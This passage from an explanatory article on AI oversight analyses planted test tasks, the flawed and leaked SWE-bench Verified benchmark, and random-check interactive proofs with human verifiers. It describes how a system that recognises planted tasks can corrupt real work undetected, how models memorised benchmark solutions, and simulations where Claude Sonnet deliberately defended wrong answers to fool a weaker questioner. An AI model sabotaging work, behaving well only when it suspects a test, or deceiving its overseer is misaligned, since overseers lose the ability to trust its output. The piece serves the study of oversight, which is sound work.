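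0.995¹⁰⁰ = 0.61, or 61%

The system still corrupts 5% of its real work, but now it will probably not be caught. The table shows how quickly planted tasks become less useful as the system gets better at recognizing them.

| Planted tasks the system recognises | Chance that 100 planted tasks all miss | Planted tasks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 59 |
| Half | 8% | 119 |
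| 9 in 10 | 61% | 598 |
| 99 in 100 | 95% | 5,990 |
| All | 100% | No number is enough |

In the graph protocol, a prover with a false claim provably can't recognise the secret. Planted tasks have no such guarantee, and they may be tidier than real work or lack its usual background. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, but this defeats planted tasks only if the models suspect them more often than real ones. A system that suspects 90% of its tasks, planted and real alike, and behaves well on those, corrupts only 0.5% of its real work.

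Honest mistakes also make detection harder. Suppose an honest system gets 2% of planted tasks wrong. The overseer can't treat a single wrong answer as evidence of corruption, so it might raise an alarm only after six wrong answers in 100. It would then wrongly accuse an honest system 1.5% of the time. A system that also corrupts 5% of its work would get about 6.9% of the planted tasks wrong, and the overseer would miss it 30% of the time.

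Planted tasks are much worse at catching rare corruption. A system might corrupt only one task in 10,000, and that task could be the most important one it does. A set of 100 planted tasks would miss the corruption 99% of the time, even if the system recognised none of them.

### Hidden tests that were wrong or leaked

Hidden software tests use the same idea. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, uses real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. Tests that the model can't see then check whether the change works and whether it broke anything else.

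OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems to remove faulty ones, with three engineers checking each problem. It released the resulting set of 500 problems, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. Developers widely used it to compare models until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

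| Fault | Share of audited problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | The tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, but a correct solution could use another name |
| Tests check for extra features | 18.8% | The tests cover three faults in a maths function, but the description mentions only one |
| Other problems | 5.1% | – |

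These percentages apply only to problems that o3 found difficult, so the rate for the full set is probably lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, which left little room to measure real progress.

The other reason is that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, since both were public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems. For one problem, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both from the problem's ID alone.

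The leaks also helped models pass the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes for a later version of the software. A model without this memory could have written a working solution and still failed the tests.

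A leaked solution harms a benchmark more than it harms the supervision of a particular piece of work. If a model has memorized the correct repair for a customer's program, the repaired program still works, but the model's score on a benchmark containing that repair no longer measures how well it repairs unfamiliar programs. Leaked tests are a problem in both cases, because a model that has been exposed to them can write code that passes without working properly.

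Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and less serious leaks, and is investing in tests that experts write privately. Even private tests can lose some secrecy with use, because each time developers keep the best-scoring version of a model, they use a little information about the tests to shape the next one.

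### Random checks by a person who makes mistakes

An interactive proof normally assumes that the verifier carries out every check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* replaces this verifier with a person who has limited time and sometimes makes mistakes.

In its main example, an AI writes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that two sessions with the same speaker mustn't overlap. She then picks a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If there are J requirements and at least one is broken, she picks a broken one with probability at least 1/J. If she carries out each check correctly with probability c, the chance that a false claim passes one check is at most:

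q = 1 − c/J

The organiser keeps a score that starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q. She accepts the schedule when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. She rejects it if any check fails or she runs out of time. The paper proves that the chance of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the AI adapts its answers.

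The guarantee can require many checks. With 100 requirements, c = 0.9 and δ = 5%, q is 0.991 and the score has to reach 20. This takes 332 passed checks, so checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker. If only one question in five is random and the others follow up on the AI's answers, she needs 1,663 passed checks, because only the random questions have a known chance of finding a conflict. A long review is also likely to reject a good schedule, since one mistake by the organiser can make a check fail.

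Random checks are much more efficient when each one can detect errors anywhere in the work. Suppose an AI claims that multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, gives C. The verifier picks a random column t of 0s and 1s and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which takes far less computation than multiplying A by B. If one entry in C is wrong, the check finds it whenever t has a 1 in the position matching that entry's column, which happens half the time. The AI must commit to C before it learns t, or it could put its errors in the columns where t has 0s.

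The paper compares five of these checks with one full multiplication of two 20-by-20 matrices, at the same total effort. The aim is to accept a wrong answer at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time.

| Method | Wrong answer accepted, at most | Right answer accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the random checks meet both targets. Full multiplication would find every error if done perfectly, but a person is more likely to make a mistake in a long calculation than in a short one. The human error rates in this comparison are assumptions, and the researchers haven't tested the protocol on people.

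In simulations, a weaker model questioned a stronger one, but the probability that its questions would find an error was unknown. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to hard science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of them. When Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model and instructed to keep its defence convincing, Haiku accepted 9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

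Haiku did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, even though Sonnet had no instructions to deceive it. It accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged, but only 25% of the right ones. Questioning a stronger model is therefore not enough if the overseer can't check the replies.

### Precise claims and open-ended work

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* limits its guarantee to claims that are definitely true or false and that the overseer has some way to check. This excludes creative work and contested judgments. A precise claim may also leave out much of what people care about. For example, a schedule with no conflicts can still be bad because it puts the two most popular talks at the same time. The organiser could add a requirement about popular talks, but she can't list everything that makes a schedule good.

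A program either passes a test or fails it, but there may be no definite answer to whether it does what its users wanted. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified had to judge which details a reasonable solution could leave out. Three experts had already reviewed each problem, but they missed many of the faults.

An overseer can sometimes find a precise question within open-ended work. For example, it can put a false statistic into a report and see whether a model reviewing the report notices. The result is evidence about how carefully the model checks facts, but it is little evidence about whether the model gives good advice on the report's argument, because the overseer has no correct answer to keep secret there.
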